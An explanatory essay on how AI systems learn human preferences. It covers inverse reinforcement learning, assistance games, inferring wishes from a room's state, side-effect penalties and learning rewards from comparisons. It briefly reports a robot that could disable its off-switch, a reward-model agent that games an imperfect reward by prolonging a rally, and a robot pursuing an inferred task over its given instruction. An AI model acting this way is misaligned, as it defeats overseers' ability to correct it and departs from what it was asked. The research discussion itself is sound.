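| The policy of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes if the average stays the same |
| The exact total reward of every complete path | Potential shaping that leaves the starting state at zero, and the reward for events that cannot be reached |
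| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behavior of any length | The reward for events that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons between such stretches | At least the scale of the reward, and the reward for events that cannot happen |

People who make mistakes reveal more about how much they value something than people who don't. A perfectly rational owner takes the detour around her vase whether it is worth 3 or 300 to her, so her choice doesn't show which. A noisily rational owner makes more mistakes when less is at stake, so the frequency of her mistakes measures how much she cares. This only works if her mistakes follow the assumed formula, a warning Skalse and colleagues give about noisy comparisons.

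Most of this ambiguity does no harm if the robot only needs a good policy in the environment where it watched its owner. But the robot's situation always differs a little from hers. Suppose she can squeeze between the vase and the wall without touching either, but the robot is wider and would knock the vase over and break it. She can't break the vase by squeezing past, so her behavior doesn't constrain the reward for that outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, a learned reward function can take any values and still fit the old data.

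The proof relies on reward functions that can score each outcome of each action separately. A designer can avoid its conclusion by requiring the same penalty for a broken vase however it was broken. This restriction is sensible, but the designer has to think of it because it can't be learned from observation.

Data from several environments also reduce the ambiguity. If the owner rearranges the furniture so that the detour takes twelve steps, and she still takes it, it is very hard to believe that she is indifferent. If she still takes it after lending the vase to a friend, she probably just likes that side of the room. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will transfer to new environments, even without being fully identified, if the environments it was learned from differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes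 (formally, their transition matrices must be linearly independent). A house provides some of this variety without deliberate experiments, since people move furniture for their own reasons.

### Separating what people want from how badly they plan

One ambiguity about a person's values remains no matter how we change her surroundings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R), which it can divide in many ways into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

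The most troubling explanation of the owner's detour around the vase reverses both her values and her rationality. Multiplying everything she wants by −1 means that she gains 1 for each step and 10 for breaking the vase, so the direct path is worth 14 to her and the detour 6. Changing her rationality from 1 to −1 means that she tends to choose whatever is worst for her. The exponents are still −14 for the direct path and −6 for the detour, so the detour again has a probability of 0.9997. This owner wants to break the vase, but she will behave exactly like the careful owner in every room, whatever the furniture. A robot that accepted this explanation would break the vase to help her.

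Armstrong and Mindermann find that a learner can't rule out the second account, absurd as it seems, by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program for the backwards owner is the program for the careful one with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple. Some useless accounts are even simpler. In one, she has no preferences and just does what she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and at each moment wants to do exactly what she is doing. A short program can build either of these accounts from her policy alone.

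They also argue that the true account of a person is probably more complex than these, since it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part is a conjecture, and the whole analysis depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. The problem remains even without the conjecture, because the careful owner and the backwards one differ only by minus signs, so a simplicity prior gives them almost equal probability.

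If a robot knows only a person's policy, then whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior makes the result at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

People regularly infer one another's wishes, so they must be adding something to what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as a mistake. One simple assumption, that people get what they want more often than chance would allow, rules out the backwards owner. Others are harder to state. For example, the owner might leave her wine glass at the edge of the table every evening. She may not mind if it falls, or she may be careless with something she would hate to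 lose. Her friends would have an opinion about which it is, based as much on what they know about glasses and people as on watching her.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No formula for human error is exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inference gets worse as the formula becomes less accurate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. If the learner has the person's discount factor wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one can reach 0.5. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

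Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner discounts at 0.99 per step, and it infers a reward function that includes a potential of 1,000 on the rug. At 0.99 this potential cancels and doesn't affect anyone's choices. If she really discounts at 0.98, it leaves a surplus of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, each time someone steps onto the rug, which is as much as the vase is worth. Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of this size is easy to make.

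Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as damaging. An owner with a faint preference for one of two equally long routes might take it 50.25% of the time, and an owner with the opposite preference might take it 49.75% of the time. A robot would need tens of thousands of walks to tell the two owners apart, even though their preferences are completely opposed under Skalse and Abate's measure. The problem can also arise with strong preferences, because a tired or distracted person's behavior may barely reflect them.

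These are worst-case results. A learner biased toward small rewards would never assign a potential of 1,000 to a rug, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of the damage. They also find that assuming the wrong positive value for rationality is harmless, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

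A learner may get no warning that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy which gives every action some probability has a reward function that explains it perfectly under the maximum entropy model. The learner can therefore find a reward function that fits the person's behavior but doesn't match what the person wants.

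### Building in more about people, and what recent methods recover

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways researchers have tried to improve the model of human behavior. Some build particular human failings into it by hand, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Others learn the model of human error from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this has to start from some assumption that the data can't provide.

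*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with inattention, a failing that matters when feedback is sparse. Somebody teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much else to think about. In the paper's model, each feature has its own weight and its own rationality, and only their product affects behavior. If the product is close to zero, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the weight or the rationality is low.

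People tend to hold steady whatever they are attending to, so the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. A language model picks out the features likely to matter in the task. The robot then tells the person what it is unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for a few more demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this method recovered reward functions better than asking random questions or passively watching.

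Other recent work tries to recover less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first estimates the person's policy, then uses a fixed convention to pick one reward function from the many that differ by potential shaping. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that leaves a player's best responses roughly unchanged, rather than the exact reward. This goal is reasonable when the learner only has to predict or influence the other player, but a robot that should act on its owner's behalf in new situations needs to recover more than that.

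*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they fit an expert's behavior. In tests on simulated robots, instruction-following in small grid worlds and Android phone tasks, the recovered code was accurate and trained strong policies. The code is also readable, which might matter more than it seems, because a learner could as easily write a line that awards 10 points for a broken vase as one that deducts them, and the owner could spot that mistake in seconds.

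*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the use of IRL in post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text. The identifiability results also apply there. When a developer infers a reward function from a model's answers, or from people's judgments of them, other reward functions would fit the same data equally well.

### Assistance games

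*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes learning what someone wants from wanting the same thing for oneself. In its example, a robot with perfect IRL watches its owner in the morning and learns that she wants coffee. If the robot then took her reward function as its own, it would want coffee too, whereas a useful robot would want her to get what she wants.

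"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models value learning as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The reward in each round depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it. Both receive the person's reward, so the robot has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to reveal it.

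The definition specifies the robot's motive but not how to produce it. A developer training a real agent still faces the problem Byrnes illustrated with Ahmed's queue.

The game adds to IRL a person who knows that the robot is learning. Ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always her best choice. In their example, she can make two items, staples or paperclips, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. She values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

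They also compared the two styles of teaching on a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstration also visited the other good areas, and the robot did consistently better afterwards. The teacher in these tests was a program, so the results show what a good teacher could achieve but not how well ordinary people would teach.

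Deliberate demonstrations are promising when feedback is scarce, because a person who knows what the robot needs to learn can convey a lot in a few actions. For example, a robot's owner might walk up to a vase, stop, and go around it with exaggerated care. But the robot has to recognize that she is teaching. If it mistakes the demonstration for her normal behavior, it will greatly overestimate how much she values the vase.

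Solving such games exactly is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the problem to planning for a single agent that is uncertain about the state, which is exponentially easier than the general case. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that exact planning still takes too much computation for a robot to do while working, and looks for cheaper strategies that keep the cooperative structure. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a simplified, repeated version, in which the person takes one action based on her private knowledge and the assistant responds.

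Most houses also contain more than one person. The owner's partner may think the vase is hideous, and if the robot adds up everyone's rewards, he has a reason to exaggerate his dislike. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, so people may gain by misleading the robot about what they want. They explore how this can be limited when people have to give something up to mislead the robot. If the partner can only show his dislike by taking a twelve-step route to the sofa every evening, he may decide to tolerate the vase instead.

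## Inferring preferences from the state people leave behind

A robot can learn from its owner's walks only if it is there when she takes them, but it can learn from the state of her home as soon as it arrives. If a vase is intact in the middle of a room she has used for years, that is some evidence that she doesn't want it broken. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a value learning method on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They argue that people have already partly arranged the places they live in to their liking, so a robot can learn about their preferences from the state in which it finds a place. People also tend to leave these preferences out of their instructions, because it is easy to forget a wish that the room already satisfies.

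In the earlier example, the detour around the vase adds two steps to the owner's path. She takes it with probability 0.12 if she is indifferent to the vase and 0.9997 if she assigns a penalty of 10 to breaking it. If she has crossed the room twenty times, the vase is intact only if she took the detour every time. The probability of that is 0.12²⁰, or less than one in a quintillion, if she is indifferent, and about 99% if she cares.

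This assumes that the owner decides on each crossing separately. If she planned all twenty together, breaking the vase once would save her 40 steps, so an intact vase would suggest that it was worth more than about 40 steps to her.

An intact vase is evidence that she cares about it only to the extent that somebody had a chance to break it, so the robot also has to account for whether she has crossed the room. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that nobody has walked there since the vase arrived. The vase would then have about a 10% chance of being intact even if she were indifferent. Starting from even odds, the robot would put the probability that she cares at 91%, instead of almost 100%.

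### Summing over possible pasts

The method of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), is maximum causal entropy IRL without a demonstration. It uses the same noisily rational model of a person and the same weighted sum of features, with weights θ. Let s₀ be the state in which the robot finds the house, and suppose that she had been acting there for T steps. The model gives a probability to every complete history of those steps, which is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each action and each result. The robot saw none of this, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀:

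p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The best weights are those that make s₀ most probable. To find them, the robot starts from a guess and repeatedly moves θ in the direction that raises log p(s₀ | θ) fastest. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. Applying this rule to the whole sum and then to each history in it gives the direction:

∇ log p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | s₀, θ) × ∇ log p(history | θ)

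The factor on the right is the ordinary IRL adjustment, which is how the robot would change the weights if it had watched that history. The factor on the left is the probability of that history, given the state of the house and the current guess at θ. The robot therefore averages what it would have learned from each possible past, counting more likely pasts more heavily.

Suppose the current guess is that the owner doesn't mind breakages. No history that ends with an intact vase contains a breakage, but the model predicts that an indifferent person would probably have broken the vase by now. The adjustment therefore increases the estimated penalty for breakages. As with an owner who takes the detour on every trip, this estimate would grow without bound, so Shah and colleagues add a prior that discourages large weights.

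With five possible moves at each step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of twenty moves. The robot doesn't need to list them, because histories that have reached the same state have the same possible futures. It can work forward through time one step at a time, keeping running totals for each state. This works only if the robot can list the states and already knows how actions change them.

The inferred reward is of little use alone. The method assumes that the person, whom the paper calls Alice, was aiming for something like s₀, so the inferred reward is usually highest when everything is left as it is. Shah and colleagues therefore multiply the reward from Alice's instruction by a number λ, which sets how much the instruction counts, and add the result to the inferred reward.

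### Tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds where they wrote both the instruction and the state Alice had left behind. They compared it with a robot that follows the instruction literally and with two robots that receive a penalty for changing the world. One penalty applies to any difference from the features of the initial state. The other, relative reachability, applies when the robot makes states harder to reach.

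| World | Instruction only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
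| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first world, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. RLSP learned to avoid breaking the vase. It also learned a slight preference for carpets, but only because most of Alice's plausible routes crossed them.

The toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any difference from the starting state broke the train immediately, because this stopped its position from changing. The RLSP robot left the train alone and gave no weight to its position, since Alice's preferences did not help explain where the train was.

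In the apple world, the robot has no instruction. Alice started with an empty basket, which now holds two apples. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot picked more. Neither penalty gives a robot a reason to pick apples.

The battery world has a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with two spare batteries and now has one. RLSP correctly inferred that she wanted the train to keep running, but it also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries. One missing battery and a running train fit both explanations about equally well. The robot correctly put the remaining battery in the train, but in another house the same mistaken belief could lead it to throw spare batteries away.

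### The vase that nobody walks past

RLSP failed in the room with the far-away vase. Alice starts in a corner, and no sensible route to her goal goes near the vase, but the robot's shortest route goes through it. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. An intact vase is therefore almost equally probable under both hypotheses, so the inferred penalty for breaking it stays near zero and the robot breaks it.

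The inference is sound, because this room contains no evidence about whether Alice cares about the vase. But the robot uses only a single best estimate, so it treats a weight near zero as if it had learned that Alice was indifferent. A robot that kept a 50% probability that she cared could have gone around the vase.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the test without telling the robot where Alice had started. It treated every starting position as equally likely, including the purple door, from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. This time it gave breakages a negative weight and avoided the vase, but only because it considered trips that Alice never made. In the first room, the same uncertainty weakened the penalty for breaking the vase, because the robot also considered pasts in which Alice never came near it.

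Real houses contain many objects like the far-away vase. For example, the owner never drives a wheeled machine under the sideboard, so the intact cables there are no evidence of whether she would mind a robot tearing them out. Robots are useful partly because they do things people don't, and the state of a house provides the least evidence about whether people would mind those actions.

The robot also has to assume a value for T, the time that Alice has been acting. If T is too small, the robot learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it. But the robot misjudges what Alice wants done. For example, if it thinks she picked only two apples in a hundred steps, it will conclude that she doesn't want apples very much.

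### Simulating the past with neural networks

No robot can list every state of a real living room. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, developed a version called Deep RLSP that needs neither a list of states nor features chosen by hand, though it still needs a simulator of the environment. One neural network guesses which action led to a given state, and another guesses what the state was before that action. By alternating between them, the program runs backwards from s₀ to a possible earlier state. It then runs forwards from there, using the policy that fits its current guess at the person's reward. The adjustment is the difference between the two runs:

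change in θ ∝ feature totals of the backward run − feature totals of the forward run

If the current guess is that the owner wants the vase broken, the forward run breaks it. The backward run starts from a room with an intact vase, so the adjustment raises the estimated value of intact vases. Another network learns the features by compressing and reconstructing states. Lindner and colleagues kept this step separate because a single state contains too little information to train a whole reward network, which might just learn to reward that exact state.

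They tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies that are standard in robotics research. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP between one and fifty snapshots of that policy at work. The table shows the average total reward for each method when given a single snapshot. "Resemble the snapshot" simply rewards having features similar to the snapshot's. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the action taken and the next state.

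| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemble the snapshot | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| "Cheetah" runs forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| "Cheetah" runs backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, penalized for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The simple rule beat Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks. Each snapshot includes the speeds of the joints, so a single moment of running contains most of the information about how to run. Deep RLSP did better on more unusual skills. From one state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg while moving slowly forward, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. The simpler rules produced nothing similar. Deep RLSP needed fifty states to match a jumping skill closely.

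Lindner and colleagues found the backward-running networks hard to train, and in the skill tests they simulated at most ten steps into the past, whereas an owner has had years to arrange her living room. The snapshots also came from programs that had each optimized one reward function. The results therefore show that a computer can recover a goal from its effects when the premise holds, but not that people's homes satisfy the premise.

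### Penalizing change instead

A designer could also skip the inference and make the robot reluctant to change things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such schemes in a general form, where the robot receives:

task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, while still letting it break eggs if somebody asks for an omelette. It has to outweigh the small gain from the shortcut without outweighing the large reward for the omelette.

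Their measure of distance, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. If half of all the states of the house contain an intact vase, breaking the vase makes that half permanently unreachable and incurs a penalty of up to 0.5. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

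The choice of baseline matters just as much. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, robots with a relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had never acted solves this. But with that baseline, a robot that earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt then put it back to break, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. But if a robot driving on a winding road would crash by doing nothing, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

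They expect RLSP to interfere as the sushi robots did, because it also treats the starting state as good. The RLSP robot let the toy train keep moving, which partly answers this concern, but a train's movement, unlike eating a meal, is not an irreversible change.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a broader penalty, attainable utility preservation. It measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

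penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the return that the robot could get under the i-th extra reward function. The robot scales this penalty, multiplies it by a strength λ, and subtracts it from its reward. Surprisingly, the extra reward functions can be random. In a world where the robot could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, five random functions were enough to prevent this, presumably because a stuck crate gets in the way of almost any goal. The full method, attainable utility preservation, passed all five tests, while relative reachability passed three. In one of the two tests that relative reachability failed, the robot could disable its off-switch. Doing so increases what the robot can do, and only attainable utility preservation penalizes increases as well as decreases.

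Both penalties protect the far-away vase because they require no evidence that anyone cares about it. For the same reason, they discourage changes that people want, such as putting the last battery in the train. They need less information about people than RLSP does, but still need some. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which would not be available to someone setting up a robot in a real house. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this still requires a way to recognize which outcomes are undesirable.

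The same trade-off appears in agents built on language models. Research on these agents has mostly measured side effects in tests, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), whereas reinforcement learning researchers have long trained agents to avoid them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favors for one another, and some favors are traps that can harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the share of trap favors that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of the errors an action later caused seemed to work better, since agents could keep granting favors but in safer ways.

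Penalties for change rely on much the same assumption as RLSP. Shah and colleagues point out that doing nothing is an appealing baseline because people have already put the world in some order.

### What language models infer from rooms and routines

A language model learns from human text how people keep their homes, so it can interpret a room without simulating anyone's past actions. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, tested this with 72 online workers, who each arranged six sets of household objects in a virtual pantry, fridge or similar space. They then gave a program five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and it had to place the missing objects.

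ContextSortLM uses GPT-4, an older language model, to write rules for each earlier arrangement. It merges these rules into one description that can allow several places for an object, then fills in the incomplete arrangement. It put 59% of objects on the surface that the person had chosen. A similar system that summarized the person's habits in prose managed 53%, and one that used a single earlier arrangement managed 44%. A smaller network that saw only the current scene managed 31% to 37%, but it also lacked a language model's general knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from missing the earlier scenes.

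Knowing the particular person may matter more than knowing about people in general. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, trained a small model from scratch on one person's five earlier arrangements. It matched ContextSortLM's score of 59% without using a language model. Passing uncertain cases to a language model raised the score to 61%.

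They also tested whether programs could tell when an object should stay where it was. A language model invented the users for this test. ContextSortLM left 22% of the objects that should have stayed in place, and the small model left 56%. This may be the more important skill for a robot meant to respect unstated wishes.

Some preferences leave little trace in a room. An owner may always wipe the counter before she puts the plates out, but the finished kitchen would look the same in either order. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, compiled 290 preferences of various kinds and showed models three recorded episodes of a simulated person's behavior. The models then had to name the preference that applied to a vague new instruction. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is no longer the company's latest model. It read the episodes as written logs.

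| Kind of preference | Without the episodes | With the episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Where things go and how to handle them | 82% | 92% |
| The order in which to do things | 19% | 78% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 85% |

The model's prior was nearly enough to infer preferences about storage and handling, but inferring the preferred order of tasks required observations of what the person did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video, averaged 58% with the episodes and 23% without them. The models were much better at acting on a preference than at inferring it. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the right preference about storage or handling, its plans were almost perfect.

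All of these tests make the inference easier than it would be in a real home. The 72 workers were real people, but they didn't have to buy the objects, share the fridge or live with the result. The other users were simulated, and the researchers or a language model had given them definite preferences.

### When people didn't choose the state

A room may be the way it is because its owner likes it that way or can't change it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't easily tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be.

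RLSP deals with part of this problem, because it considers what the person could have done. If a tenant has no way to repair a damp wall, the wall will be damp whatever she wants, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences from it. However, the method misses preferences for good things that people didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but RLSP would not infer this because people did nothing to put it there.

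This defense depends on the robot knowing what the person could have changed, and it might easily be wrong about this if she is poor. Suppose the robot arrives in winter and finds the living room at 14 °C. It thinks such a cold room is 90% likely if the owner prefers it cool, and 5% likely if she prefers it warm and can afford the heating. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes she can afford the heating becomes 95% sure that she likes the cold. But if she prefers a warm room and can't pay for it, the cold room is also 90% likely. A robot that thinks there is a 50% chance she can't pay ends up 65% sure that she likes the cold, and one that knows she can't pay stays at 50%. Knowing about the constraint prevents the wrong conclusion, but the robot still doesn't learn what she would want if she had the money.

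Physical limits cause a similar difficulty. One of the imaginary users in Collin and Ayub's tests keeps everything on low and middle shelves, within reach. A robot that copies her will correctly store the things she fetches herself, but it may also keep the things it fetches for her on those shelves when she would rather have them out of the way.

Accidents should matter less, because a robot can average out a noisily rational person's mistakes over many observations, though it can't do this with a single state. Even with five earlier arrangements, ContextSortLM is sensitive to a stray placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. When Collin and Ayub deliberately misplaced two out of ten objects already in a scene, they found only small effects, with ContextSortLM's accuracy falling by 1.4 percentage points. But these errors were random, whereas a constraint such as a low income affects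 every room in the house in the same direction.

Conflict can produce a state that nobody wanted. Two brothers who fought over a bedroom may have left a strip of tape down the middle of the floor, although each wanted the whole room. RLSP assumes that one person with one reward function produced the state, so it would infer that this person wanted the tape there. Lindner and colleagues accept that places shaped by several people who limit what each other can do will probably need new algorithms.

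Two people might also have had unequal power. Suppose the owner's books are in the attic because her partner put them there. The attic looks the same whether she agreed or gave in, so even a model that includes both people would need other evidence of how much say each had. She may also have stopped wanting the books downstairs because she never had a chance of keeping them there. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, and it would mislead even a robot that asked her directly.

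How much harm these mistakes do depends on how the robot uses what it infers. If it treats the inferred wishes only as reasons to be careful, it won't throw out the books in the attic, which is fine. If it treats them as goals, it may carry the books back up after she has finally brought them down. The apple-picking robot used its inferences as goals. Shah and colleagues themselves doubt whether this is desirable, since a robot might perform a task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

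Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a chore is a way people want their house to be different from how it is now. Even a careful robot will therefore face conflicts between what it infers from the house and what it is told to do. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could tell Alice when its inferences conflict with her instruction and ask her for more information. In the cold living room, it would only have to ask whether she would like the room warmer if heating were free.

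## Using a small number of human judgments

A robot that asks its owner about the heating takes a little of her time, and she would soon switch it off if it asked about everything. A few of her judgments can still guide much of what it learns if it applies each one to situations she never saw and asks only when her answer could change what it does.

### Learning a reward function from comparisons

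In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Early attempts to teach reinforcement learning agents with comparisons used hand-coded features and fairly simple tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, and developers later used it to train language models.

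Their system runs three processes at once. The agent acts in its environment and learns from the rewards that a reward model predicts. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asks a person which is better. The program also keeps refitting the reward model to all the answers so far, using Bradley and Terry's formula:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp Σ r̂(clip 1) / [ exp Σ r̂(clip 1) + exp Σ r̂(clip 2) ]

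Here r̂ is the predicted reward for one step, and each sum runs over the steps of a clip. This is the noisily rational person of inverse reinforcement learning again, but now she is judging behavior instead of producing it. The fitting process minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

If she chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If she called the clips equally good, both are ½.

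Suppose the owner prefers a clip in which the robot goes around the vase to one in which it knocks the vase over. If the reward model gives both clips the same total, it predicts her choice with probability 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred clip's total were higher by 2, the probability would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.13, so training raises that clip's total relative to the other's. People make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. This keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%, which limits how much one mistake can distort the reward model.

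With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than the same learning algorithm trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that took people less than an hour.

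People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For an Atari game, 5,500 comparisons cover 11,000 clips, or three to six hours of play, while learning to play well can take thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that these labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That may be true for a company that can hire contractors, but needing fewer labels would still help with a household robot, whose owner is unlikely to watch 11,000 clips.

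The timing of the judgments also mattered. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model may be inaccurate. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for comparisons throughout training, but less often as it went on.

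The researchers also had to keep the environment from revealing the goal. In the standard version of some robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can infer something about what its designers want even if it never sees a reward. They removed these endings so that human judgments were the agent's only guidance.

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an agent has plenty of experience but rarely sees its reward, and it has to do well even in situations where the reward is hidden. The unlabeled experience may help it learn about human values as well as physics. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents learn about the preferences of people in their environment as a by-product of training. A program that predicts those preferences needs less data if it can use what the agent has learned.

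### Reading a written reward function in context

Because a programmer writes a reward function with only some situations in mind, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as evidence about the true reward function instead of as a definition. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behavior in the environment where she expects to use or test the robot:

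P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior in that environment)

A higher β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns this around to give the probability of each true reward function.

Suppose the programmer wrote "one point for arriving at the dock" and tested the robot in an empty laboratory. A penalty of any size for breaking vases would not have changed its behavior there. She was therefore equally likely to write this reward whatever she thinks of vases, so the robot should keep its prior beliefs about how much she values them.

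The robot should draw a very different conclusion from the same line of code if she tested it in a laboratory with a vase on the direct route. Suppose breaking the vase would cost 10 if she cared about it, the detour costs 2, and she could have written either this reward or one that makes the robot go around the vase. With β at 1, the probability that she would choose this reward, under which the robot breaks the vase, is 0.0003 if she cared and 0.88 if she didn't. Starting from even odds, the robot should become more than 99.9% sure that she doesn't care.

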